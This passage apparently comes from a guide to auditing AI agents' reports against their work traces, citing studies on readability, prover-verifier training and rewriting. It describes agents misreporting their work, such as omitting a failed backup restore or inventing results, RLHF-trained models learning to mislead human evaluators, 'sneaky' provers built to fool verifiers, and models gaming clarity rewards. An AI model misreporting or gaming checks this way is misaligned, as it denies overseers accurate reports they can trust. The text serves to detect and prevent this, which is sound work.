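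The comparison with people is the stronger answer because the reader model caught 171 of the 191 replies that people failed, and it would have passed most of them if it could decode everything that agents write. The comparison also used 300 replies in agents' ordinary writing, whereas BabelTele tested text that was made unreadable on request. But the result holds only for text like that in the test. None of the eight agents in the main study was a Gemini model, so the result gives little evidence of how well a Gemini reader would judge a Gemini agent. And if developers start rewarding agents for passing a reader model, the agents may learn a style that passes but still baffles people. The auditor should therefore collect new human labels whenever the agent or the reader model changes.

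Another model can't replace those labels. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) used models to classify statements. The models agreed with one another at a kappa of 0.67 to 0.80, but with human coders at only 0.46 to 0.52. If two reader models both pass a report, they may have missed the same problems.

Requiring quotations stops the model from answering from its own knowledge, but it doesn't show that a person could understand the quoted text. To check that, the auditor can show the manager the question "Could the backups stop again?" and the quotation "recurrence path still open", and ask whether the quotation answers the question. This takes her a few seconds, and she can do it for the four or five questions her decision depends on without reading the whole report. But she will see only the problems that those questions cover.

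Based on the counts in the validation study, an auditor could reasonably fail every report with two or more gaps automatically and have people read the rest. In the 300 labelled replies, this would have cut the human reading by 117 replies, or 39%, and wrongly failed seven of the 109 good ones. People would still have to read the replies without a gap, because 28 of those 108 were bad. If that is too much work, they can read a random sample of these replies to estimate how many bad reports the reader model let through.

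## Checking a clear report against the record of the work

The checks so far help an auditor find out what a requester will believe after reading a report, but not whether that belief is true. An agent that invents a result can still define every term and name everything precisely, and a reader model that sees only the report and what the requester has seen will find no gaps. The auditor therefore also has to check the report's faithfulness, which is its agreement with the trace, including what it leaves out.

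### Four kinds of report

Suppose that the agent has repaired the nightly backup. To make sure that the new copy is usable, it tries to restore one file from it, and the attempt fails. It could report this honestly or dishonestly, and clearly or unclearly (constructed for illustration):

| | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | "The backup ran last night, but I couldn't restore a file from it." | "The backup ran last night, and I restored a file from it." |
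| Unclear | "Nightly green, restore leg red." | "Nightly green, restore leg verified." |

The operations manager might ask what a "restore leg" is after reading either of the unclear reports, and if that report is false, her question could expose it. But she has no reason to ask about anything in the clear but unfaithful report.

A clarity score can't distinguish the honest report from the false one when both are clear, and it may favour the false one. An honest account of the failed restore should also explain what the agent doesn't know and what the manager should do about it. The false account has nothing unresolved to explain, so it is shorter and easier to follow. If developers train an agent on clarity alone, it can raise its score by leaving out the failure.

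### Does better writing expose dishonesty?

The critic who raised the problem of the comfortable falsehood is right that a clarity score rewards whichever version of a report is easier to accept. The critic also thinks the score does harm by smoothing over the reports that most need to stay rough. But a true report doesn't have to be rough, since "I couldn't restore a file from it" gives unwelcome news in plain words.

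Supporters of clearer writing can reply that it makes dishonesty easier to spot. In the earlier example, better writing left 10 badly written reports and 10 dishonest ones, which raised the dishonest share to 50%.

That arithmetic works only if somebody knows which reports were misleading. Suppose requesters discover eight of the 10 badly written reports by asking what a phrase means, but only one of the 10 dishonest ones. Of the nine misleading reports they know about, one is dishonest, or 11%. Only a check against the trace would find all 20 and give the 50% figure.

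The reply also assumes that the number of dishonest reports stays the same. If training on clarity raises it from 10 to 40, dishonest reports make up 80% of the misleading ones. A misleading report is then stronger evidence of dishonesty, but only because the agent has become less honest. Some of the remaining reports may be honest mistakes, for example if the agent misread a tool's output. So the reply is sound only if someone compares the reports with the traces, and even then a mismatch doesn't prove that the agent meant to deceive.

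### Why readers don't notice

People are poor at judging from an explanation whether an AI's answer is right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 301 people estimated the probability that a model's answer was correct. Each person saw 40 exam or trivia questions, with answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o.

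For 179 of the participants, the researchers varied the length of the explanation. The long versions had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. The shortest, at about nine words, stated only the model's confidence in its answer. People were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Given one right and one wrong answer, they would rate the right one higher about 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with the nine-word statements, compared with 50% by guessing.

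The models' internal probabilities ranked the right answer higher 75% to 78% of the time, compared with 59% to 60% for people who read the models' ordinary explanations. When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the cases in which the wording ("I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure") matched the model's internal confidence, people's estimates were closer to the truth. An auditor should therefore also check whether a report sounds more certain than the evidence in the trace justifies.

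Most participants knew little about the subjects of the exam questions, so a requester who knows her field may do better. The models are also old, but the result is mainly about how people read. In a later experiment with 1,364 participants, reported in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025), seeing a model's answer also made people more confident, especially if they saw the model's stated confidence too.

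In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people who checked claims using a model's explanations were less confident than those who used retrieved passages, whether their judgements were right or wrong. But both groups were still overconfident when they were wrong.

### When training makes wrong answers more convincing

Training on human approval can make this problem worse. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested two models with 7 billion parameters before and after such training. One model answered questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its answers. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, with the passage in front of them. The other model wrote programs, and 10 students had ten minutes to judge each one and could run the code. None of the evaluators knew which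 version of the model had produced the output.

| Task and training reward | Change in approval, in percentage points | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward based on people's judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, reward based on chatbot users' preferences | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing two simple tests | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

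The models' real accuracy barely improved. The last two columns cover only the questions and problems that a model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in difficulty can't explain the increase. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds versus 540), so they didn't become careless either.

The two models became misleading in different ways. The question-answering model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so the students relied on a few tests of their own, and its incorrect programs often passed them. A clarity score would have penalised the confusing programs but would probably have rewarded the more consistent false arguments.

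When Wen and colleagues rewarded real correctness instead, the models' wrong outputs misled people far less often, so the original reward was the likely cause. The models are small by current standards, and the reward for programs only imitated how the students tested code. The results are therefore better evidence that a reward can have this effect than of how often it does in 2026.

### Training answers to be checkable

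One way to prevent this is to reward an answer only if it is both correct and easy to check. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen et al., 2024) tests this on grade-school math problems. A large model, the prover, writes solutions, and a much smaller model, the verifier, estimates whether each one is correct. The prover should convince the verifier with correct solutions in its "helpful" role and with wrong ones in its "sneaky" role.

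Training alternates between the two models. The researchers first train the verifier on right and wrong solutions, then train the prover against it. The prover's reward depends on *V*′, which is the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score for the prover's other attempts at the same problem:

- −1 if *V*′ is zero or below
- *V*′ if it is above zero and the solution suits the role
- −*V*′ if it is above zero and the solution doesn't suit the role

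Suppose a wrong solution scores 0.8 above the average. The sneaky prover would get a reward of 0.8 for it, and the helpful prover would get −0.8. The researchers add the sneaky solutions to the verifier's next round of training, so the prover has to find new ways to fool the verifier.

To see whether people benefited, Kirchner and colleagues gave human checkers 45 seconds per solution. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reports that training the prover only for right answers had made its solutions harder to check, with people making nearly twice as many errors on them as on less optimised ones. With prover-verifier training, people judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately over successive rounds, and by the end these were as easy to judge as the original model's. The sneaky solutions became harder to catch, but this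 result comes from a pilot study that the researchers think may be flawed.

The method made the prover less accurate. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) report that it was right 60% of the time, compared with 80% for a model trained only for right answers. They tried to avoid this loss by using one model to solve the problem and a second, the translator, to rewrite the solution in a form that a verifier can check. The solver was right 57.0% of the time, and the translated solutions were right 56.9% of the time. Their own version of the original method reached only 22.3%, possibly in part because that prover couldn't reason before writing its proof. Kim and Lee didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check.

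Neither method can replace a check of the trace. Both need problems with known answers during training, and the reason a particular backup stopped isn't known in advance. Kim and Lee count a translation as faithful if it has the same final answer as the solver's solution, even if its reasoning differs. An agent's report could pass that test while describing an experiment the agent never ran.

### From the report to the trace

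The check has to run in both directions, because a report can contain false claims and can also leave out important facts. Checking the claims takes four steps:

1. Split the report into separate claims, and mark the ones that the requester's decision depends on.
2. Check all of the marked claims and a random sample of the rest.
3. For each claim, find the step in the trace that supports it. The best evidence is something a tool returned, such as a log entry or a test result. If the agent only wrote "restore works" in its notes, that is another claim, not evidence.
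4. Mark the claim supported, contradicted or unsupported.

A purely random sample can easily miss a false claim. If one of a report's 12 claims is false and the auditor checks five of them, the chance of missing it is 7/12, or 58%. If three are false, the chance of missing all three is still 16%.

Auditors can also test the person or model that does the checking by planting errors. They might change "14 days" to "40 days" in a few reports, or delete the mention of a failed test, then count how many of these changes the checker finds.

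### From the trace to the report

No amount of checking claims will reveal a fact that the agent left out, so the auditor also has to start from the trace:

1. Before reading the report, list the failures, changed plans and skipped tests. Error messages, repeated commands and edits to test files are good places to look.
2. Mark the events that could change what the requester does.
3. See whether the report mentions each marked event in words the requester would understand.

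The list shouldn't include every mistake. The manager doesn't need to know that an agent mistyped a file name and corrected it a second later, but she probably does need to know if it dropped its original plan because the company's system denied it access.

### A worked example

The corrected report on the backup, in which the agent asks the manager for two decisions, would pass the checks of wording and references. It contains about 12 claims about the backup and the proposed changes. Suppose that the trace supports nine of them (75%) and contradicts none. The other three go further than the evidence:

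- The agent wrote that nobody is responsible for the program that deletes old copies, but it only found a blank "owner" field.
- It wrote that the new check would let the backup start after a crash, but it never ran the check.
- It gave ten minutes as the time the database would be offline, which was its own guess.

Going from the trace to the report, the auditor lists five events:

| Event in the trace | Affects what the manager does | In the report |
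|---|---|---|
| The agent suspected a full disk, then ruled it out | No | No |
| A search of the logs timed out, and the agent repeated it | No | No |
| The agent left the deletion program alone because it found no owner | Yes | Yes |
| The agent tried to restore a file from last night's copy and failed | Yes | No |
| The agent wrote the new check but didn't test it | Yes | No |

The report mentions one of the three events that matter. The failed restore is the most serious omission, because the manager will believe she has a usable copy from last night. The failure also makes her decision about keeping older copies more urgent. Checking the report's claims can't reveal this omission, because a log entry showing that the program finished without an error supports the claim that "last night's backup succeeded".

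The auditor should keep the two percentages separate. An agent can raise the share of supported claims by claiming less, and it can raise the share of events mentioned by listing everything that happened, which makes the report too long. One serious omission should fail a report, whatever the percentages are.

### Getting help from a model

A trace with thousands of steps is too long for most auditors to read. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that converts a trace into a step-by-step table, called a structured report, and then into a prose narrative. Another model helps write both after the agent's work is done, so they are separate from the agent's own report.

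The program splits the user's request into requirements. At each step, a language model judges three things about each one:

- whether the agent's next action treats it as settled
- whether something the agent wrote supports it
- whether something a tool returned supports it

Every "yes" must point to a place in the trace, and ordinary software rejects invalid pointers. If the agent treats a requirement as settled and neither source supports it, the program labels it "ungrounded". If a tool returned the evidence but the agent carried on as if it hadn't, the program uses the label "missed external evidence". An auditor could start with these labels when looking for unsupported claims and omissions.

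Vineis and colleagues tested the program on 32 traces of agents answering questions with tools. For each trace, a person built a reference table by hand. The researchers compared these tables with 63 structured reports. The program produced 32 of the reports, and the same language model produced the other 31 by filling in the whole table from one prompt. On average, the program's reports matched 81.6% of the reference entries, and the single-prompt reports matched 6.1%.

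The scoring was very strict, because one wrong pointer made an entry count as an error. The 6.1% figure probably understates how useful the single-prompt reports were, since people judged most narratives based on them to be at least partly faithful to the trace.

People rated 89 narratives of three kinds. The table gives the share of favourable ratings for the 86 that a judge model also rated:

| | Based on the program's report | Based on the single-prompt report | Written directly from the trace |
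|---|---|---|---|
| At least partly faithful to the trace | 100% | 87% | 48% |
| Contains the essential information | 94% | 48% | 70% |
| Clear and well organised | 94% | 87% | 57% |
| Good explanation overall | 97% | 55% | 22% |

The same narrator wrote the first two kinds of narrative. When it worked from the weaker report, the narratives' ratings for essential information fell by almost half, but their clarity ratings fell only from 94% to 87%, which could be due to chance. An auditor who looked only at clarity would hardly have noticed the difference. Asking a model to summarise the trace directly also worked poorly. Its narratives were rated poorly, and it produced none for 99 of the 548 traces in the full study, even after up to 20 attempts.

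The judge model approved too many of the directly written narratives, 83% overall compared with people's 22%. It was better at detecting unfaithful narratives when it could compare them with the program's structured report, and flagged 14 of the 16 that people had found unfaithful to the trace. It also flagged 20 of the 70 that people had accepted, so a person should review whatever it flags, which would mean reading 34 narratives instead of 86.

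These results come from question-answering tasks, which are simpler than repairing a database, and from a small set of human ratings. The method also depends on a complete trace. If the software around the agent didn't record the failed restore, neither a person nor a model could tell from the trace that the agent had left it out of its report.

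## Repairing the text and testing it again

If too many reports fail the audit, the auditor can change the agent's instructions or have another model rewrite the reports. A developer can also change the agent's training. These remedies suit different faults, and each can do damage that a clarity score won't detect.

| Remedy | What it can mend | Cost | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction that applies throughout the work | Length and tone | A few lines of text | The agent does worse work |
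| Instruction at the moment of reporting | Undefined names, missing answers | One message per report | Reports grow longer |
| Translator that sees only the report | Odd phrases and metaphors | A small model | The meaning changes |
| Rewrite by a model that sees the trace | Undefined names, missing results | One call to a model, with a long input | Failures sound milder |
| Training | Habits that survive instructions | A developer's time and computing power | The model learns to please the scorer |

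### A word limit

The simplest instruction is a word limit. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes one that the company added to Claude Code's system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's first message) because Claude Opus 4.7 tended to be verbose. The line limited text between tool calls to "≤25 words" and final responses to 100 words "unless the task requires more detail". Anthropic shipped it with Opus 4.7 on 16 April 2026, after several weeks of internal tests showed no harm, and withdrew it four days later.

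Users had been complaining since early March that Claude Code was getting worse. Anthropic blamed the word limit and two earlier changes (a lower default for how long the model thinks, and a bug that deleted its past reasoning). It had undone the two earlier changes by 10 April. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the system prompt to see what each one did, and used a broader set of evaluations than before. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, so Anthropic withdrew the limit on 20 April.

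Anthropic doesn't explain why a limit on prose would make code worse. One possible reason is that the model uses its messages between tool calls as notes, which it rereads as it works, and 25 words leave little room for a plan. Anthropic also doesn't report whether the shorter messages were easier to understand.

Reports written under a word limit may well be harder to read. The clear account of the backup repair, which scored badly on the Flesch-Kincaid formula, has 45 words, while the dense one, which begins "Stale-lock gate tripped post-crash", has 11. An agent with a 25-word limit could send only the dense one. A word limit also encourages hyphens, since "post-crash" counts as one word and "after a crash" as three. Training with a length penalty made a small model drop optional words, and a limit in the instructions may have a similar effect, though nobody has tested this.

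Limiting a report's content is safer than limiting its length. An auditor could ask the agent for the three findings that matter most to the requester's decision, each with a full explanation. The auditor should test how either limit affects the agent's work as well as its reports, because an instruction the agent reads before starting could change how it does the work.

### Direct and conditional wording

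Anthropic's limit had an exception for tasks that need more detail, which helps only if the agent notices that the exception applies. An experiment on coding agents suggests that agents often might not notice. Many software projects contain a file of standing instructions for agents, usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?* (Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues, 2026) added one rule to this file for 86 tasks from 10 projects. The rule required the comment "# @tracked" under the first line of every Python function that the agent added or changed.

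The rule had four wordings: a direct instruction, the same instruction with a reason, a condition ("If you add or modify…") and a prohibition ("Never add or modify… without…"). Each agent did every task three times with each wording. A session counted as compliant only if every added or changed function had the required comment.

| Model | Direct | With a reason | Conditional | Prohibition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
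| Claude Opus 5 | 78.0% | 77.2% | 64.2% | 70.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 71.6% | 49.4% | 35.6% | 17.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 6.7% | 20.4% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 1.3% | 0.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

Three of the four models followed the conditional wording significantly less often than the direct wording or the wording with a reason. The fourth, Qwen3-Coder-Next, almost never followed the rule. Tsuchida and colleagues left out sessions in which the agent changed no function, so the condition was true in every session they counted. They suggest that an agent overlooks a conditional rule more easily because it first has to judge whether the condition applies. Giving a reason helped gpt-oss-120b, hurt Sonnet 5 and made no clear difference to Opus 5, so no single wording is best for all models.

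The experiment didn't test prose style. It used one rule and one sentence for each wording, and a program can check for a comment much more easily than for a clear explanation. It is still a reasonable starting point. "Define every name that the requester hasn't seen" is probably better than "If a name might be unfamiliar, define it". The second wording also leaves the agent to guess what the requester knows.

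### Listing what the report must contain

Jiang and colleagues tested instructions for the report itself. They took 256 points, 32 for each of their eight agents, at which the agent had to reply to its requester. They had the agent rewrite each reply in several ways while keeping the earlier work the same.

One version added a notice that the user had seen only their own messages and the agent's earlier replies. Another repeated the notice when the agent was about to report and told it to answer the latest message first, say what it had done, give the result and the next step, say where to check the evidence, and "define any name they have not seen". In three more versions, the agent wrote in a new conversation, where it had the user's messages and files and either the full record of its work or a list of its results.

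| How the agent wrote the reply | Replies that failed | Errors and omissions per reply |
|---|---|---|
| No added instruction | 52% | 1.41 |
| Notice about the reader | 50% | 1.34 |
| List of required contents | 43% | 1.07 |
| New conversation, full record | 47% | 1.37 |
| New conversation, list of results | 49% | 1.45 |
| New conversation, full record, list of required contents | 42% | 1.16 |

The list of required contents cut failures by about 10 percentage points (95% interval 3 to 17). The notice alone cut them by about 3 points, which could be chance. Anthropic's advice to tell Fable 5 that the reader saw none of its work is therefore probably not enough by itself, although Fable 5 was not among the eight models tested. Once the agent had the list, starting a new conversation made no measurable difference, so the auditor can append one message to the existing conversation instead.

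The list helped Claude Opus 5 most, cutting its failure rate from 72% to 53%. MiniMax M3's rate rose from 53% to 59%. With only 32 replies per model, a change of that size can easily be due to chance, so an organisation that uses one model should run its own test.

The figures for errors and omissions come from another language model, the checker, which compared each reply with the agent's work record. Jiang and colleagues don't report checking its judgments against human ones. The checker also flagged "downplayed problems", meaning failures and caveats that a reply hid or softened, but the reported figures leave these out. So the list seems to have made the replies more accurate, but we can't tell from the study whether it also made them downplay problems more.

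### Keeping the full record

A post on kuber.studio criticises popular instructions that make agents write in short, friendly sentences or in Simplified Technical English, a restricted form of English for technical documents. An agent follows such instructions while it works, so it keeps compressing its findings, and the user doesn't notice what it dropped because the result reads well. The loss can grow when one agent summarises its findings for another, which then summarises the summary for the user.

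In the post's example, a helper agent runs six tests and reports, "Most tests passed, although there was one issue worth looking into." This sounds pleasant but is useless to an agent that has to fix the problem. The post recommends stating instead that five of six tests passed, which one failed, why, and how to reproduce the failure.

That sentence is vague, but plain prose doesn't have to be. An agent could write "Five of the six tests passed. The sixth failed because an outdated cache entry was still there after a restart", and put the name of the test in an appendix. But the worry about timing is sound, and the harm from Anthropic's word limit is consistent with it, since the limit applied while the agent was working. The author proposes letting agents keep and exchange exact records, and writing the version for people only at the end. The requester then gets a readable report, and an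 investigator can still find every error message.

### A translator for Claudish

The rewriter that needs the least compute is a small model that sees only the text. Deng, Nie and Shieber (2026) built one in *Compile by Training* that translates Claudish into plain English. They began with a written specification that requires the translator to use direct English, remove redundant contrasts and structural metaphors, and preserve the meaning. Larger models then wrote example inputs and outputs that fit the specification. The standard setup uses 2,400 different pairs, two thirds from GPT-5.4-mini and the rest from GPT-5.5.

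These examples train an adapter, a small set of parameters added to a 0.6-billion-parameter model without changing the model's own parameters. Training takes about a minute, and users can run the adapted model on their own computers. A second adapter translates from English into Claudish. The website completed 100,747 translation requests between 22 August and 2 September 2026.

That number shows demand, but Deng and colleagues don't report testing whether the translations keep the original meaning. The paper's headline accuracy of 83.6% was measured on a benchmark of other text tasks. Deng and colleagues also warn that a model trained on artificial examples may inherit the errors of the models that wrote them.

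Even a perfect translator of this kind would have only the text to work from. It could turn "recurrence path still open" into "this could happen again", but it couldn't determine what an agent meant by "R07". A wrong guess would be worse than the original label, because the operations manager would be less likely to question it. To test the translator, someone who has read the trace should compare perhaps 100 sentences with their translations and look for changed numbers and for conditions or doubts that were left out.

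### Rewriting with the evidence at hand

A model that can consult the underlying material has a better chance of explaining a label. *FS-Researcher* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tried this with two research agents. The first collects web pages and writes notes, and the second writes a report from them. When the first agent did 10 rounds of research instead of five, the reports grew from about 25,000 to 29,000 characters, their style became denser and more technical, and their readability score fell from 51.93 to 51.66.

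The researchers then had the writing agent use the notes to rephrase the report. It had to add context and examples, reduce jargon and define technical terms without changing the main arguments. Readability rose only slightly, from 51.66 to 51.92, and the other scores hardly moved. The scale compares each report with a reference report, and 50 means the two are equal, so the report's own mark rose by about 1%. A judge model gave the scores without human raters, and the test covered only 10 research questions, so the gain could be chance. The researchers had also based the rephrasing instructions on what they saw in this benchmark, so they left the step out of their standard system.

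How the agent drafted the report mattered more. Reports that it wrote in one go scored 46.46 for readability, compared with 51.26 for reports that it wrote and checked one section at a time. The reports written in one go also scored lower on every other measure, so the judge may simply have thought they were worse overall. The agent had to check each section for overused jargon and unexplained abbreviations, which is hard for an agent that knows every term, and the reports still became more technical as the notes grew.

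Jiang and colleagues got a much larger effect by having DeepSeek V4 Pro rewrite the agent's reply. They gave it the request, the work record and the same list of required contents, and it could use only facts from the record. The failure rate fell from 52% to 36%, and errors and omissions fell from 1.41 to 1.13 per reply. In one case, Opus 5 had written "read_file truncates at ~8k characters". The rewrite replaced "read_file", the name of a tool the requester had never seen, with "the file-viewing tool".

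Failures fell from 72% to 47% for Opus 5 and from 25% to 13% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but stayed at 59% for GLM-5.3. DeepSeek V4 Pro is an open-weight model that anyone can download, so an organisation with suitable computers can use it to rewrite confidential reports without sending them to another company.

Five annotators confirmed the improvement. They judged the original or rewritten reply at 83 points, without knowing that two versions existed. On average, 52% of annotators failed an original reply and 32% failed a rewrite, a difference of 20 percentage points (95% interval 10 to 32). The reader model's failure rate fell by only 13 percentage points on the same replies, so the model's results understated the benefit.

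The reader model's verdicts also suggest that rewriting can spoil a good reply. The model failed 42 of the 83 originals and 31 of the rewrites. In 21 cases it failed the original and passed the rewrite, so the other 21 failed originals still failed after rewriting. The remaining 10 failed rewrites must have replaced originals that passed. Rewriting only the failed replies would have left 21 of the 83 failing (25%), compared with 31 (37%) after rewriting everything. Some of the changes from pass to fail are probably the reader model's mistakes, but they are a good reason to leave acceptable reports alone.

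### Choosing among several drafts

The agent can also write several reports and keep one that passes. Jiang and colleagues tested this at 100 points with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The model wrote 16 drafts with no added instruction and 16 in a new conversation with the list of required contents. A draft counted as usable only if the reader model accepted it twice.

| Number of drafts | At least one usable draft, no instruction | At least one usable draft, with the list |
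|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 52% |
| 4 | 65% | 84% |
| 16 | 81% | 97% |

When the model writes four drafts with the list, at least one passes 84% of the time, so it can usually write an acceptable report, though a single draft often fails. If every draft had an independent 52% chance of passing, the figure would be 95%. It is lower because some reports are harder to write than others.

The last row is probably too optimistic, because more drafts give the reader model more chances to pass a bad one. In the earlier comparison with people, the model passed 10.5% of the bad replies. If it made such mistakes at random, it would pass at least one of 16 bad drafts 83% of the time. Asking it twice removes some random mistakes, but not those it would make again. An auditor who uses this method should have people read a sample of the winning drafts and include the cost of every draft and check.

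### What developers say about their models' writing

Selecting or rewriting drafts doesn't change the agent's writing habits, which only the developer can train away. Anthropic says it tries to reduce verbosity through training, prompts and changes to how its product displays the model's thinking.

Statements about particular models are hard to use as a standard. According to The Closing Window's *Opus 4.7 is Terse* (2026), the release notes say that Opus 4.7 has a more direct tone, uses less validating language, follows instructions more literally and adjusts the length of its answers to the complexity of the task. The author found the model harder to follow on complex work, so he wrote a custom style that tells Claude to spell out its reasoning and define terms where they appear. He also built tests to catch similar changes in later models.

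Anthropic called the same model "quite verbose". Both descriptions could be accurate. Anthropic was concerned with the total number of tokens, which can include reasoning that the user doesn't read, so a model may use many tokens and still explain too little.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* quotes a customer who says the model explained its reasoning "more clearly than any model we've used", but 82% of Opus 5's replies failed in Jiang and colleagues' study. The customer had given the model feedback throughout work on the customer's own software, and so probably recognised many of the names it used. Companies also choose which customers to quote. A claim about clarity is useful to an auditor only if it comes with a description of the reader and a test that others can repeat.

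### Even information as a training signal

Clark and colleagues point out that developers can also reward models for communicating well. They mention the improvement from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 in the same passage, though their counts can't show what caused it. One possible reward is based on uniform information density, the theory that speakers spread information fairly evenly so that no part of a sentence overloads the listener. Keeping an optional "that" is one way to do this.

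Li and Xu (2026), in *Uniform Information Density-Based Preference Optimization*, turned the theory into a reward for training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers:

*r* = *β*[*αG* − (1 − *α*)*L*]

*G* is the standard deviation of the log probabilities of all the words (strictly, tokens) in the answer. *L* measures sudden jumps. For three words in a row with log probabilities *a*, *b* and *c*, the jump is |*a* + *c* − 2*b*|, and *L* is roughly the average of these values. Three words with surprisals of 2, 3 and 4 give a jump of 0, while surprisals of 2, 8 and 2 give a jump of 12. The reward therefore allows a text to become gradually denser but penalises a single very unexpected word. *β* sets the scale, and *α* sets the balance between *G* and *L*.

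Li and Xu trained two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters. They compared the larger one with a version trained using SimPO, an established method that rewards the average log probability of the preferred answer. Each method won about half of the comparisons.

| Benchmark and judge | SimPO | Li and Xu's method |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled wins, GPT-4 | 51.9% | 49.0% |
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled wins, Llama 3.3 | 60.8% | 63.2% |
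| Arena-Hard, wins, Llama 3.3 | 66.6% | 62.7% |
| MT-Bench, score out of 10, Llama 3.3 | 7.3 | 7.5 |

Most of these differences are small, and Li and Xu put the error on AlpacaEval at about 2.5 points. The judges were language models that rated general quality, so the results don't show that either method makes answers clearer to people.

The reward is also a flawed measure of clarity because the probabilities come from the model being trained. An agent that coined "stale-lock gate" two hours ago may find the phrase predictable when it writes the report, while the manager has never seen it. The text can then score as smooth even though it is full of jumps for the manager. A developer could calculate the probabilities with a separate model that has seen only what the requester has, but Li and Xu didn't test this.

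### Satisfying the score without being clearer

In one experiment, Li and Xu set *α* to 1, which removed the penalty for sudden jumps, so the reward depended only on the spread over the whole answer. The 7-billion-parameter model's answers averaged 1,500 tokens before training, 812 after training with a reward for a wide spread, and 7,221 after training with a reward for a narrow spread. Both trained versions did worse than the original, winning 10% and 5% of length-controlled comparisons, compared with its 19%. Li and Xu think the model probably exploited length, since "lengthy nonsense" effectively reduces the spread.

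A model can improve its clarity score without making the text clearer, even if it doesn't intend to. If the developer rewards a low readability grade, the model can write short sentences full of short, unexplained labels. If a judge model gives lower scores to reports with loose ends, the model writing the report can leave out failures.

An agent can game even a reader model that has to quote its evidence. Suppose training deducts a point for every name the reader model can't resolve. The agent could avoid the deduction by explaining what happened to the backup. It could also write "The stale-lock gate is the gate that checks for stale locks". The reader model could quote that as a definition, but the manager would learn nothing from it. Or the agent could leave out the subject altogether, along with the warning about the next crash.

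A better reward would use questions written from the trace, such as "Could the backups stop again?", and count how many a reader model answers correctly from the report alone. Leaving out the warning would then lower the score. But a reader model can understand phrases that baffle a person, so the developer would still have to test the reports on people, and should keep those people's verdicts out of the training.

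### A before-and-after test

To find out whether a remedy worked, the auditor compares reports on the same tasks with and without it.

1. Fix the reader profile, the questions and the pass mark before making the change. Use tasks that played no part in designing the remedy.
2. Produce both versions. If the remedy affects only the report, write both reports from the same trace. If it affects the work, as Anthropic's word limit did, run each task from the beginning both ways.
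3. Remove anything that identifies the version, and mix the reports in random order. Each reader should see only one version of a report and shouldn't know that another exists. Alternate the versions, so that every reader judges some of each.
4. Give both versions the same reader test.
5. Check both against the trace for false claims and omissions, and count softened failures separately.
6. If the remedy affects the work, compare the rate of task success as well.

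Comparing the two versions of each report separately makes the test more precise, because easy and difficult tasks affect both versions equally. Suppose that a share *b* of the reports fail before the change and pass after it, and a share *c* do the opposite. The improvement is *b* − *c*, and measuring it to within a margin *E* takes about

*n* = 1.96² × [*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²]/*E*²

tasks. In the rewriting experiment, the reader model's verdicts give *b* = 21/83 and *c* = 10/83, an improvement of 13 points. With 83 tasks the margin is also about 13 points, so these verdicts alone could barely rule out no improvement at all. A margin of 10 points would take 137 tasks. Comparing two separate sets of tasks would take 186 in each. If several tasks come from one project, the auditor needs more, as before.

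Small losses in task success are harder to detect. If the two versions lead to different outcomes on 10% of tasks, measuring the change to within 3 percentage points takes about 430 tasks. A test with 137 tasks has a margin of about 5 points and could easily miss a drop like the one Anthropic found. Most organisations can't rerun 430 long jobs, which is a practical reason to prefer remedies applied only after the work is finished.

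The auditor should accept the change only if fewer reports fail, the number of misleading reports does not rise, and any loss of task success is too small to matter. The auditor should write down the limits for misleading reports and lost task success before the test, since an auditor who sees clearer reports may be tempted to excuse a few more errors. Anthropic now plans to test every change to Claude Code's system prompt separately on each model, keep measuring the effect of each line, and introduce risky changes gradually. An auditor with fewer resources can keep a fixed set of tasks and repeat the test whenever the model or its instructions change.
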